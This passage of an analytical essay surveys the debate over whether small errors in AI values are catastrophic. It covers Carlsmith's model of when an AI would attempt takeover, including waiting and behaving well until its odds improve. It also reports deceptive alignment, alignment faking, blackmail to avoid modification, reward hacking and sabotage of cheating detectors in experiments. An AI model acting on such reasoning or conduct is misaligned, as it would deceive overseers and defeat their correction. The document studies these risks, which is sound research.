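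Another objection is that agents may not look for whatever best fits their own concepts. A person who values friendship doesn't search for the being that would most strongly trigger their sense of "potential friend". The image that most strongly activates the brain's face-detecting circuits might look monstrous, yet people are content with ordinary faces. If an AI's values influence both which plans it thinks of and how it scores them, it may never look for plans that exploit its own errors. It would still favour such a plan if it found one, so this protection depends on how widely it searches.

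Another weakness of the analogy is that people are very good at recognizing faces but much worse at recognizing good futures. They largely agree about what a face looks like, and anyone can spot and discard one made of green goo, but a flaw in a plan for society might become visible only after people had lived with it for decades. The training data might include plans that look wonderful to people but would turn out to be terrible, and a system that learned human judgements perfectly would learn to approve of them.

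### What counts as a small error?

Using Grace's d requires a way to measure the distance between two sets of values. In the discussion of her 2019 challenge, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argued that the main difficulty lies in this requirement, because goals that are close together in a neural network's internal representation may be disastrously different for people.

The size of an error depends on how it is measured, and counting changed pixels in an image can rank a harmless error above a serious one. If a checkerboard of one-pixel squares moves sideways by one pixel, every pixel switches between black and white, but a person sees the same pattern. Changing one digit in a photograph of a contract alters only a few pixels, but the contract may then be worth ten times as much.

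Wentworth also thinks the relevant measure of how close two outcomes are depends on the scenario. If a single AI quickly takes over, closeness is determined by which outcomes that AI treats as similar. In an economy run by competing AI companies, outcomes with similar profits might count as close even if people cared a lot about the difference.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that machine learning seems good at learning measures of distance. Simple hand-written rules for vision or speech would be very fragile, but trained systems handle both tasks well. He acknowledged that image models misclassify adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly to cause such errors, but he attributed this to the data. He predicted that a system that could also touch objects, hear them and watch how they respond to its actions would learn concepts much more like ours.

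Wentworth agreed that such a system might learn roughly the human concept of a tree, but he did not expect the same for human values. He argued that a network can predict well without using human concepts, and that even if it did learn the right ones, nobody would know how to confirm it. He considered a safety argument useless if nobody could verify it. He compared relying on such an argument to building the world's largest bridge from a standard design because earlier bridges had stood, without simulating the new one.

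Shah answered that he was making a prediction and had never claimed a guarantee. He also conceded part of Wentworth's worry. He thought things were reasonably likely to go badly if developers froze a system's learned picture of human values and then greatly increased its capabilities, although he expected real systems to keep learning. In any case, he wanted an AI that tries to help people, as a personal assistant does without a full account of their employer's values, rather than one that guesses people's values and optimizes them. Wentworth doubted that this avoided the problem, since helping somebody still requires concepts such as wanting.

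Much of their disagreement is therefore about the standard of proof. Shah could be right that training will probably produce human-like concepts even if Wentworth is right that nobody will be able to check beforehand. Someone deciding whether to deploy a system would then have to weigh a favourable forecast against the harm an error could do, which is small for a photo classifier but enormous for a system whose mistakes nobody can reverse.

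### Errors that are not near misses

The researcher Evan Hubinger raised a possibility that would make d large however good the data were. Training might produce a system that has its own goal, understands that it is in training, and behaves well so that its developers will deploy it unchanged. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Further training would no longer move such a system's goal towards the intended one, because good behaviour earns the same reward whatever the goal is, so the goal could be almost anything. Hubinger added that a system with a slightly wrong goal could also become deceptive after deployment, if it came across the strategy and saw that it would help.

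Grace accepted this exception in 2022, writing that d would probably be unacceptably large if such systems arose and might be very small if developers avoided them. Her face analogy doesn't help with this question, because an image generator doesn't change how it draws faces when people stop checking.

The computer engineer Wei Dai worried that people do not know what they value, particularly in situations nobody has faced, so designers cannot specify those values and an AI cannot simply infer them from human behaviour. Some researchers suggest that an AI could learn how people would want to deliberate about their values. Dai thinks this would itself be a large philosophical and social project, because people have no settled view about how to deliberate either.

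Population ethics provides an example. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for somebody, so creating extra happy people does not in itself improve the world. Other views count each additional happy life as a gain. Everyday choices about food, work and friendship provide very little evidence about which view is right. A system trained on such choices would have to settle the question some other way, and its answer could determine how it used most of the universe's resources. Many people might regard the outcome as a catastrophe whichever view the system adopted.

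Dai's problem would remain even if machine learning copied human judgement without error. He worried that the arrival of advanced AI might be humanity's last good chance to get its values right, after which any remaining errors would be permanent. He was less worried about whether an imperfect AI would be worse than present institutions, and the problem does not necessarily imply that it would be.

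### Understanding values and pursuing them

Language models made the dispute more concrete because they can answer questions about values in plain words. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that GPT-4 should have made researchers at MIRI more optimistic. He starts from an essay by Yudkowsky in which a person whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be farther from its centre, and a literal-minded genie throws her out. Barnett points out that GPT-4 generally does what people intend and can tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person.

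Barnett separates the problem of specifying a function that gives the value of any outcome, as judged by people, from the problem of making a powerful AI care about maximizing that function. He claims that MIRI researchers once described both problems as hard, and that a model people can question openly comes close to solving the first. As evidence, he cites a 2017 talk in which Soares used Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom as a fairly realistic picture of AI. The broom floods a room because it was told only to fill a cauldron. Barnett doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

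Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misread the history. He said he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. In his view, the difficulty was always in getting a goal into the AI's preferences, not its predictions. He argued that the complexity of human values matters because that step is unreliable, and more can go wrong when the goal contains more information.

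Participants then asked how much information the step would need if a language model already held most of it. A short program could tell an AI to ask the model what is good. One sceptic answered that a program could just as easily dial a random telephone number and ask whoever picked up. Others thought this comparison unfair because a stranger would be slow and know nothing about the decision, while a model built into the AI could follow its reasoning.

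A large language model plausibly contains far more information about what people want than the half-megabyte lower bound in Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's example, but little of that information may concern the outcomes a maximizer would choose.

This exposes a gap in Barnett's argument. He describes the goal as a function that an AI could optimize safely, but his evidence is that GPT-4 gives sensible verdicts on cases people might ask about. Sensible verdicts on those cases do not rule out extremal Goodhart. Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand better than human moral judgement, and he may be reading the old essays correctly. But for a strong optimizer, Soares's question about the most face-like image also applies to verdicts about futures.

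Yudkowsky's distinction between predicting human preferences and holding them is also hard to test. Some researchers ask how anyone can know that a model merely predicts these preferences, given that it acts on them fairly consistently. Others grant that current models care about people's preferences in some sense, but say the question was always whether they would do so robustly, and point out that users can still talk models out of their safeguards. If "caring" means behaving well under more pressure and in stranger situations, experiments can measure at least part of it.

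### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares presented their current case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, then, in words quoted by *IABIED Book Review*, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". The argument has three steps:

- Training by current methods gives an AI a tangle of strange drives that happen to earn reward in training, so the world it would most want is worthless to people.
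- A superintelligent AI could take over the world and then optimize hard for what it wants.
- If anyone builds such an AI by these methods, the result will therefore be a world with almost nothing that people value.

Their main analogy is with evolution. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that a taste for sweet and fatty food led our ancestors to eat well, until technology gave people fast food and biscuits. The new environment widened what had been a small gap between what humans wanted and what helped them survive. An earlier essay, *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, adds that human tastes have odd details that would have been hard to predict, such as liking ice cream frozen but not melted. It predicts that trained minds will care about similarly odd things that correlated with whatever their training rewarded.

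In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says the book does not rely heavily on the fragility of value because current technology is too poor to produce a near miss. He expects an AI whose goals look partly right in training but have their maximum somewhere entirely different, rather than one that values everything except music and freedom. In the terms used earlier, this is extremal Goodhart with a large initial error. His argument differs from the old fragility argument, although it depends on the same mechanism.

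In the book's online supplement, *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what's the problem?* argues that a superintelligence would face extreme cases all the time, because its intelligence would open up options that no human or AI has had before. Another page, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, considers whether an AI might pick up some concern for people from its training text, as humans pick up minor interests. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt it, and describe caring about people in the right way as a narrow target.

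Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book offers very little empirical evidence for such a strong conclusion. The book's defenders reply that an argument about future systems can be sound even though those systems don't exist yet. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* goes further, and holds that the systems to worry about can privately plan how to bring about outcomes in the real world, and that the only known examples are humans and some human groups.

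Anyone who holds that good behaviour in today's models is no evidence of safety should not count bad behaviour as evidence of danger either. Carlsmith thinks people worried about AI often treat each alarming incident as a sign that alignment is hard, but don't treat the many uneventful interactions as a sign that it is easy.

### How human-like do safe motivations need to be?

Carlsmith responds to the book in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, written shortly before he joined the AI company Anthropic. He thinks it quite plausible that AI motivations will be alien, but he is less sure than Yudkowsky and Soares. Language models learn human concepts such as honesty early in training, before developers shape their behaviour. Early humans had no concept of reproductive fitness, so evolution could not have aimed their motives directly at it.

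For the sake of argument, he also accepts that any slightly wrong long-term goal leads to a nearly worthless world if an AI optimizes it hard enough. But he says developers only need an AI that follows instructions and refuses options such as deceiving its operators or seizing power, not one with a long-term goal they would be happy to see optimized that hard. Such a refusal concerns the action itself, and he argues that it can tolerate more error than a goal for the whole future.

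To illustrate this, he invents a concept, "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training and testing but differs in some other cases. Suppose one AI is safe partly because it cares about honesty, and an otherwise identical AI cares about schmonesty instead. The second AI could still be safe, because the two concepts may also agree in the unusual cases that matter. Two people rarely have identical ideas of honesty, but someone who trusts one of them in an unfamiliar situation need not expect the other to lie.

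Carlsmith thinks refusing bad options is more like sorting pictures of cats than producing the most cat-like image possible. An image classifier may mislabel adversarial examples that would never fool a person and still label new photographs reliably. Producing the most cat-like image would require a much better match with the human concept. He reasons that an honest person rules out lies and then chooses on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest action available.

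The comparison weakens when the AI searches hard for profitable plans among those its filter allows. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is a dishonest plan that schmonesty wrongly permits, and that any such plan would be more profitable than every honest one. An AI that considers a single plan will almost certainly be honest. If it considers 1,000 independently drawn plans and takes the most profitable one allowed, it will be dishonest about 10% of the time. With 100,000 plans, it will almost always be dishonest. So a filter can fail even if nobody maximizes it directly, when the AI's goal favors the bad plans that the filter lets through.

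Carlsmith calls this problem the nearest unblocked neighbour and regards it as one of the biggest obstacles to his approach. He notes that it would arise even if the AI had exactly the human concept of honesty, so strange concepts are not its main cause. Most gaps in a concept of honesty also lead to something much less serious than an attempt to take over the world. He would like to see an argument for what he calls the fragility of corrigibility, the claim that slightly different decision criteria would lead to catastrophic power-seeking even though they produced identical behaviour in training. He thinks nobody has yet made that argument well.

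He worries about strange motives because they make it harder to predict what an AI will do in new situations, and one of them might give it a reason to deceive its developers. He calls it extremely scary to rely on such motives in systems smarter than people. He is optimistic mainly about AIs of intermediate ability, which he hopes could help researchers find a safer way to build their successors.

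### Small flaws in training

In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares cite as warning signs that Anthropic's Claude models cheated on coding problems and pretended to share their developers' aims, and that other models tried blackmail in laboratory tests to avoid modification. These cases show that training does not reliably produce the intended behaviour. But Carlsmith observes that models have mostly misbehaved for reasons people can understand, such as finishing a task or protecting a value they had learned. He has not seen a worrying case of a model going rogue in pursuit of a truly alien long-term goal.

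Experiments that add a known flaw to training test more directly whether small errors stay small. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes without telling the user. The examples contained nothing about ethics or AI. When the researchers asked the model eight unrelated open-ended questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some that said AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers. In an extended version in *Nature* (2026), the rate reached as much as 50% for some models.

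This result counts against a simple reading of Grace's analogy, since a narrow flaw in the data changed behaviour in areas the data did not cover. But a control experiment makes the result look less alien. When the user in the training examples asked for equally insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security, the broad misbehaviour did not appear. Only the reason for writing the code had changed. A person would see a large moral difference between the two sets of examples, and the model's behaviour suggests that it had learned the same distinction. This is modest evidence on Wentworth's question about distance, because it suggests that the network's measure resembles the human one.

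*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, supports this interpretation. It identified patterns of internal activity that correspond to a "misaligned persona" and largely control the effect. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. The flaw had apparently strengthened a kind of character that the model had already learned from human writing. The error was large, but people could recognize and reverse it.

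Flaws that arise during ordinary training may be harder to remove. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. Once it learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with malicious users and reason about harmful goals. When asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Standard safety training made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted more independently.

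The remedy again depended on what cheating meant in training. When the training instructions described it as acceptable, the model still cheated, but its broader misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. Developers could not have detected this drop by measuring how often the model cheated, because that rate stayed high either way.

In these experiments, small flaws often grew into larger ones, but in ways that people can understand. This gives some support to Grace and Carlsmith, who expect trained systems to learn roughly human concepts. It is less reassuring about which of those concepts a system will act on, since human writing describes villains as well as helpful assistants. None of the experiments tested what these models would do with a much wider range of options, and all relied on misbehaviour that the researchers could provoke and recognize.

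## Does the thesis matter only for a system that could take over the world?

In an AI takeover, one or more AI systems gain control of the future that people cannot reverse. Systems with that control would have far more options than any model in these experiments. Yudkowsky's examples assume something like a takeover, so the fragility thesis might seem irrelevant to weaker systems.

In 2024, Carlsmith separated three questions that arguments about AI risk often conflate: how bad the world would be after a takeover, why an AI would attempt a takeover that would almost certainly succeed, and why it would attempt one that might well fail. The thesis helps most in answering the first and third.

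### The world after a takeover

The thesis applies most directly to what happens once an AI is in charge and optimizing hard for slightly wrong goals. Carlsmith thinks strong concern is reasonable in that case. Grace is less sure, and in her 2019 challenge she suggested that an imperfectly aligned AI might still create what people would recognize as a wondrous utopia, even if they could have designed a better one with thousands of years to think about it.

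The two views differ on which errors ruin the outcome. Neither implies that a takeover is likely, and someone could accept the thesis in full while thinking that no AI will ever try to seize control.

### When takeover would be easy

The usual explanation of why an AI would try is instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps an agent achieve almost any goal. Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) lists five factors that determine whether an AI has enough reason to act on this:

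- Satisfaction: how much the AI values the best option open to it that does not involve takeover.
- Ambition: how much it values the world it would control if it succeeded.
- Inhibition: how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way.
- The chance of success, as the AI estimates it.
- Failure aversion: how much it dislikes the result of trying and failing.

The traditional argument assumes an AI so capable that it could take over with almost no risk and by many different routes. The risk of failure would not deter such an AI, and with so many routes, it could probably find one that breaks none of its own rules. A slight preference for the world after takeover would then be enough to make it take over.

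The fragility thesis is hardly needed to explain why an AI would take over the world if doing so had no drawbacks or risks. Even if a human-run world would give the AI 99% of the value it could get by ruling, the remaining 1% would be reason enough. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI that had to make at least one paperclip and took over the world to check and recheck that the paperclip existed. Carlsmith finds the silliness of this example instructive because it shows how easy Bostrom assumed a takeover would be.

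The same reasoning applies to AIs with excellent values. Yudkowsky has described two ways to build a safe superintelligence: an AI that rules, wanting exactly what people would want on reflection and letting nobody stop it, or an AI that accepts correction even though its values differ from ours. The first has no fragility problem, but it still runs the world. An AI might turn down power because it cares about fairness, legitimacy and pluralism, but the accuracy of its picture of the ideal future would not be the reason. For an AI that can take over at will, the thesis mainly bears on whether people would welcome the takeover or hate it.

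### When takeover could fail

Now suppose the attempt might fail. Let a successful takeover be worth 1 to the AI, a failed attempt 0, and a human-run world s, and let p be its chance of success. An attempt is then worth p on average, so an AI that doesn't mind the means will try when

p > s

The system needs a chance of success greater than s, so a 6% chance is enough if s is 0.05, but it needs a better than 99% chance if s is 0.99. Bostrom's AI would need a chance above 99.99% if it were already 99.99% sure that its paperclip existed and would lose the paperclip by failing.

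Fragility can explain why s might be low. The thesis in its general form applies in both directions, so an AI whose values differ slightly from ours may expect little value from a future that people optimize intensely. A small chance of ruling would then be worth more to it than the certainty of living under human rule. Carlsmith thinks this reasoning underlies a common assumption that people and AIs will be adversaries by default, even before any AI is strong enough to be confident of winning. A machine that wanted only paperclips would have the same motive even if the thesis were false, but if the thesis is true, AIs with values close to ours might have it too.

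One reader of *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* thinks peaceful options would be worth almost nothing to such an AI. He expects almost no overlap between its values and human values, and he doubts that people could credibly promise AIs a share of the future.

A low s can also have another cause. The scale runs from failure to success, so s depends on what the AI would lose by failing as well as on what it would gain by winning. Call the loss L and the gain G. The threshold is then

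p > L / (L + G)

Suppose an AI values its own rule at 100 points and a human-run world at 99. If a failed takeover would leave it with nothing, it stands to gain 1 point and lose 99, so it needs a chance of success above 99%. But if people would respond to failure by switching it off and carrying on with work it approves of, failure might leave it with 98.9 points. It would then risk only 0.1 points, and would try with a 10% chance of success even though it is almost entirely satisfied with human rule. An AI that also values its own rule at 100 points, but a human-run world at 5 and failure at −100, would need a chance above 52.5%. Fragility can therefore motivate a risky takeover, but it is neither necessary nor always sufficient.

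A low threshold also doesn't mean the AI will act at once. Suppose s is 0.05, the AI's chance of success is 10% now but will be 60% next year, and there is an 80% chance that nobody changes its goals before then. Waiting is worth 0.48, compared with 0.10 for acting now. The AI would behave well for now, so observers could learn little from its good behaviour about how satisfied it was.

### What changes the calculation

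Carlsmith illustrates aversion to the means with an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would have to lie, steal and spend her life on the run. Even if she wanted the money badly, she might refuse because she objects to stealing.

If the AI's aversion to the means lowers the value of an attempt by c, whether or not it succeeds, the AI tries only when p is greater than s + c. When s is 0.99, an aversion of 0.01 is enough to rule out even a takeover that cannot fail. When s is 0.05, it takes an aversion of 0.95. The less an AI expects from human rule, the harder it is to deter. The claim that fragility is unnecessary when takeover is easy therefore holds only if the AI has a route it doesn't object to at all. Carlsmith distinguishes a high chance of success from a wide choice of routes for this reason,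 although he expects the two to go together.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, bases his criticism on a similar point. He accepts that power would help many agents achieve their goals, but denies that they would therefore pursue it until they had permanently disempowered humanity. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. A system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned, but it wouldn't necessarily be willing to disempower humanity for more tea. Thorstad wants an argument that AIs will care far too little about disempowering humanity, or will value something else enough to outweigh that concern. He finds none in the usual discussions of misalignment, or in the theorems that some researchers offer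 as proof that AIs will seek power.

A defender of the fragility thesis could reply that slightly too much weight on one good may outweigh everything else once the quantities are large enough, as in the earlier example of a budget that goes entirely to one good. This would explain what the AI stands to gain, but not show that it lacks scruples about how to get it, so Thorstad's demand for a separate argument is fair.

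A short time horizon also weakens the motive. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task may have no time to acquire power and use it. A longer horizon can also weaken the motive. Suppose an AI gives each year 90% of the weight of the year before, is content with the present world, and expects people to start reshaping everything to extremes in twenty years. The first twenty years carry 88% of the total weight. Even if everything afterwards is worthless to the AI, s is 0.88 when failure would leave it with nothing of value from the start.

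An AI whose goals need few resources can more easily accept a human-run world, provided people allow it those resources. Suppose people credibly offer an AI one thousandth of all resources. If that share gives it 90% of the value it could possibly get, s is at least 0.9. If it values every unit of resources equally, the offer raises s by only 0.001. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers satisfy wishes that need few resources, such as wanting a grader to give the AI's work a high score, as long as they don't catch the AI behaving dangerously. An AI that expected developers to stop doing this if it attempted a takeover would have more to lose if the attempt failed.

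Taking over can also reduce the value of what the AI wins. Carlsmith compares an AI that could win only by wrecking the world to someone who would like to be given a flourishing kingdom but can conquer it only by destroying it with nuclear weapons. Barnett, in a comment on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, adds that an AI might gain a lot lawfully by selling its labour. If it could get 40% of what it wanted that way, and fighting would reduce the value of victory to 70%, it would need a chance of winning above 57% for fighting to be the better choice. Barnett's argument concerns violent or unlawful takeover, but another commenter replied that people should also fear lawful routes, such as AIs that persuade politicians to legalize heat pollution and then build enough factories to boil the oceans.

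Some goals are about the AI's own conduct rather than outcomes. An AI that wants as few lies as possible in the world might take over to stop other people from lying, and might lie to do so. That reason for taking over doesn't apply to an AI that only refuses to lie itself, and its refusal rules out every plan that depends on deception. Carlsmith notes that fragility is mainly an idea about preferences over entire futures and doesn't fit rules of conduct well.

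Real systems may have several of these motives at once. Carlsmith imagines someone who wants to spend the week with their family and also wants to make one paperclip. Taking over the world would make the paperclip slightly more certain but would require a month away from home. Even if the thesis is true of one part of an AI's values, the AI might still have good reasons not to try to take over.

### From possible bad goals to likely ones

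Orthogonality is the claim that any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any goal. It counters the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would automatically have good goals, but it shows only that bad goals are possible. As Carlsmith points out, a gun can fire at many targets, but that doesn't mean people can't aim it.

Fragility fills this gap by making the set of acceptable goals very small. Suppose a goal has 100 parts and training has a 99% chance of getting each part right, independently. If value is the share of parts that are right, the expected result is 99% of the possible value. If a single error ruins the outcome, the chance of a good result is only 37%. Most possible goals are bad in either case, but only fragility makes a nearly accurate training process likely to fail.

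The conclusion still depends on how accurate training is. If each part came out right with a probability of 99.99%, the chance of a good result would be 99%, even though a single error would be fatal. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but one faulty method could corrupt many parts of a goal at once or none of them. Carlsmith credits the researcher Ben Garfinkel with a comparison to cars. Most arrangements of car parts do not form a working car, but that is no reason to expect the next car from the factory not to start.

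Someone could also fill the gap without assuming fragility, by arguing that developers aim so badly that they would miss even a large target. Yudkowsky and Soares now rely mainly on this argument, and Carlsmith expects many people to prefer it for systems trained on data. It needs evidence about training methods, while the argument from fragility also needs evidence about human values.

### Does the thesis assume a sudden takeover?

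Grace objected in 2019 that the argument from fragility seemed to assume an AI that takes over suddenly and then keeps its values forever. She thought that if AI instead became a large part of the world's systems while people could still change it, the outcome would depend on whether people corrected errors faster than its influence grew.

The thesis itself does not assume this, though she is right that many versions of the argument do. The thesis is about futures in which something strongly optimizes for slightly wrong values, and a slow rise to power could lead to such a future just as a sudden one could. One reader pointed out in the discussion of her challenge that people might hand over power gradually because each step seemed worth it. Speed still matters because it affects how likely people are to notice and correct an error in time to prevent such a future.

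The AI safety researcher Alex Turner concluded more broadly from the exchange that fragility depends on how the agents in question act and how the rest of the world responds. He made an exception for Yudkowsky's original sentence, which doesn't depend on how people build AI. He considered it incomplete to ask only how much harm an error in an agent's goals would do.

Wentworth thought that leaving the dynamics out was an advantage. He argued that a concept is useful when people can study it once and apply the results to many scenarios. He proposed asking when the reachable outcome that is best by a proxy v is also nearly the best by the true objective u. A sudden takeover and a slow one would give different sets of reachable outcomes, but the question would be the same for both. Turner replied that this was basically what he had in mind and that it could be a good start for research, although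 he wasn't sure there were good theorems to find.

Wentworth's version accounts for reach directly. It can also account for permanence if each outcome is an entire history of the world, because other people's ability to correct the agent then limits which histories it can bring about. But it leaves out search strength, because it assumes that the agent finds the best outcome by its own standards. The earlier example with a proxy x and a true goal x − x³/1,000 shows why search strength matters. The table gives the average true value for three ways of choosing x, when x can range from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 40.

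| How the agent chooses x | Up to 10 | Up to 40 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| At random from the top tenth | 8.6 | −17.0 |
| The highest available | 9.0 | −24.0 |

Stronger search helps with the narrow range of reachable outcomes, but with the wide range, the same proxy and the same increase in search strength turn a modest gain into a large loss. Wentworth is right that one can ask about fragility without predicting how AI will develop, and Turner is right that the reachable outcomes alone don't determine the answer. The answer depends on how they combine with the proxy's error and the strength of the search.

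### Whose power the thesis is about

After a takeover, the optimization power that matters is the AI's own. Takeover by definition gives the AI reach and permanence, so only the strength of its search remains uncertain. That strength matters most when the AI's values are close to ours.

An AI that finds takeover easy needs enough power to seize control, enough skill to find a way of doing so that it doesn't object to, and control that lasts long enough to be worth having. Its values can be fragile or robust, as long as it at least slightly prefers ruling to the alternative.

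A risky takeover is different because the AI may have little power of its own and needs only some chance of success. The people and machines that would otherwise shape the future have the strong search, the wide reach and the ability to make their choices permanent, and the AI's decision depends on what it expects them to do. The thesis can therefore matter for a system that would probably lose, provided it cares about the distant future and expects people to optimize that future hard. The same reasoning applies to smaller acts, such as resisting a shutdown or escaping from a developer's computers, if the AI sees them as steps towards a future it prefers.

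An AI can also lack a motive to take over when the danger to people is real. Suppose an AI wants one small monument to stand forever. If it ruled, it would cover the Earth in defences for the monument, and people would lose nearly everything. But it would lose almost nothing under human rule if people agreed to look after the monument. Its values are robust under human optimization, even though human values are fragile under its own. Anyone who uses the thesis to argue that an AI would have a motive to take over has to show that the AI's values are fragile too.

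## What does the thesis imply for a system that people can still correct?

The owners of an AI system that does not rule the world can usually retrain it, restrict it or switch it off. Grace argued in 2019 that the outcome then depends on how fast the system's errors do harm compared with how fast people correct them. She also asked whether, over the longer term, people can fix the errors thoroughly before AI systems come to make most decisions. She had seen little analysis of either question.

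Equally wrong goals can lead to very different amounts of harm, depending on how the harm grows and how quickly people repair it. Suppose an AI system does two units of harm every month, and people repair a tenth of the accumulated harm each month. The harm levels off at 20 units, where repairs match new damage. Now suppose that existing harm leads to more harm, perhaps because the system uses its influence to gain more. If the harm would grow by 5% a month without repairs, repairing a tenth of it each month shrinks it toward zero. If it would grow by 12%, the same rate of repair leaves it growing by 0.8% a month, so it doubles about every seven years.

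Societies already depend on corrections of this kind. Grace pointed out that companies, political processes and some individuals have goals at odds with the general good, and that law, social pressure and reform keep correcting them, though imperfectly. Turner gave the example of recommender systems, which choose what people see online. He thought that if companies had introduced them into a society that already managed the effects of machine learning well, people would have given up less of their attention and flaws in the systems' training would have mattered less.

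In 2022, Grace gave reasons to expect people to keep up with systems only moderately more capable than they are. Most human power comes from knowledge, tools and institutions that other people built. An AI somewhat cleverer than a person would depend on society in the same way, and people could refuse it legal rights or positions of influence. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with someone as brilliant as John von Neumann among them. People will also have AI tools of their own, which narrows the gap in ability and makes any loss of human control slower and easier to counter, for example by subsidizing human involvement. These arguments apply best to a single system. Grace makes an exception for an entity on the scale of a society, and thousands of copies of one model working together might come closer to being such an entity.

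### Reviewing the goal at intervals

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extend their model of a robot with an incomplete goal to include regular correction. At fixed intervals, the human sees everything that has happened and decides whether to keep the goal, replace it or switch the robot off. Switching it off leaves the world as it is at that moment.

Their first result is discouraging. In the model, a robot could raise one attribute in its proxy by a thousandth of a unit per second while lowering an omitted attribute by 1,000 units per second, because the proxy still improves. However short the interval between reviews, a robot could be wasteful enough to do net harm before the first one. By Proposition 3, the best result people can guarantee is no gain, which they get by switching the robot off at once.

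The more hopeful results assume an efficient robot, which never moves to a state if another possible state would score at least as well on the proxy while changing no attribute more and at least one attribute less. Such a robot can still take resources from omitted attributes, but only to raise the proxy.

People must also choose a proxy that includes the attributes with the highest current sensitivity, meaning those where a unit of resources adds most to utility. The proxy should value these attributes correctly given the current levels of everything else. By Theorem 3 in the paper, every efficient move that raises such a proxy within some distance of the current state also raises true utility, because it shifts resources from where they do less good to where they do more.

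Proposition 4 turns this into a schedule. Every interval brings an improvement if

speed of change × time between reviews < distance over which the proxy is reliable

At each review, the human works out which attributes now matter most and writes a new proxy for the next interval. If the robot works ten times faster, the human has to review it ten times as often.

The shape of human values affects the right-hand side. In the proof of Theorem 3, the reliable distance shrinks when utility or resource use curves more sharply, and when the included attributes are only slightly more sensitive than the omitted ones. If utility falls steeply, the system therefore needs to be slower or reviewed more often, but a flawed proxy can still be useful.

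The guarantee can stop applying before value reaches its maximum. In the earlier example of a content recommendation service, value is the sum of revenue (A), engagement (B), diversity (C) and well-being (D), and the squares of the four can total at most 100. At (4, 4, 4, 7.2), value is 19.2, while the maximum is 20. A, B and C are equally sensitive, so sensitivity doesn't show which two to use as the proxy. A robot told to raise A and B might reduce C, which lowers value, when it should reduce D.

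Proposition 5 closes this gap by also requiring the robot to leave every attribute outside the proxy unchanged. If people then keep choosing the most and least sensitive attributes as the proxy, the world converges on the best possible state. In the example, the robot would trade D for A, then D for B, and so on until all four were equal.

Both guarantees assume that people can see every attribute and judge correctly which ones matter most. That is easier than writing down all their values in advance, but most reviewers of a complicated system still can't do it.

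### How much time the reviewers have

Suppose the recommendation service again starts at (3, 3, 6, 6), where value is 18, and uses up the spare resources. In each later period, it takes one unit each from diversity and well-being and puts the freed resources into revenue and engagement.

| Periods elapsed | C and D, each | Proxy A + B | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
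| 2 | 4 | 11.7 | 19.7 |
| 3 | 3 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| 4 | 2 | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 1 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| 6 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The best time to stop the service is after one period, and value drops below its starting level of 18 after about 3.7 periods. A system that worked twice as fast would reach both points in half the time, after 0.5 and about 1.8 periods.

Reviewers who check every two periods would find a value of 19.7 at their first review. That is higher than when the service began taking from diversity and well-being, so they might well let it continue, although value has already peaked. At their second review, they would find 17.6. With the faster system, they would find 17.6 at the first review and never see an improvement.

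If value is the product of the four attributes instead of their sum, it falls below its starting level after 3.2 periods, only slightly sooner than before. By the end, the sum is 21% below its starting level, while the product is zero. In this example, the fragility of value greatly increases what people lose if they act too late but barely shortens the time they have to act.

### Learning what people want during deployment

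Marklund and colleagues suggest that an AI could keep updating its proxy while it operates. It could learn from people's feedback on what it does, ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and infer from its surroundings what the designer wants.

Their toy case suggests how much work this might save. The designer needed to supply about 4 million bits, because only one of a million groups of outcomes would turn out to be attainable and nobody knew which. If the agent first found out what it could bring about, it would need only the 4 bits for the attainable group. Even if it proposed attainable outcomes at random, and one in a thousand was safe, a person who looked at about 700 would have an even chance of finding a safe one. At a hundred an hour, that would take a day, whereas the 4 million comparisons would take twenty years. But the person must be able to recognize a safe outcome from a description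 before the agent acts.

Learning from feedback can also make a long list of possible failures matter less. Marklund and colleagues observe that designers can usually patch a reward function once they have identified a particular failure, but have difficulty excluding every failure in advance. People who can correct a system only have to catch each failure in time. If a thousand flaws each destroy a ten-thousandth of what people value before someone fixes them, the total loss is 10%. But nobody can patch a flaw in time if it destroys everything when it first appears.

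The theorems cover only fixed objectives, so how well continually updating the objective would work is still an open question. Marklund and colleagues leave it to future work to determine when such updating prevents a catastrophe.

### Corrigibility

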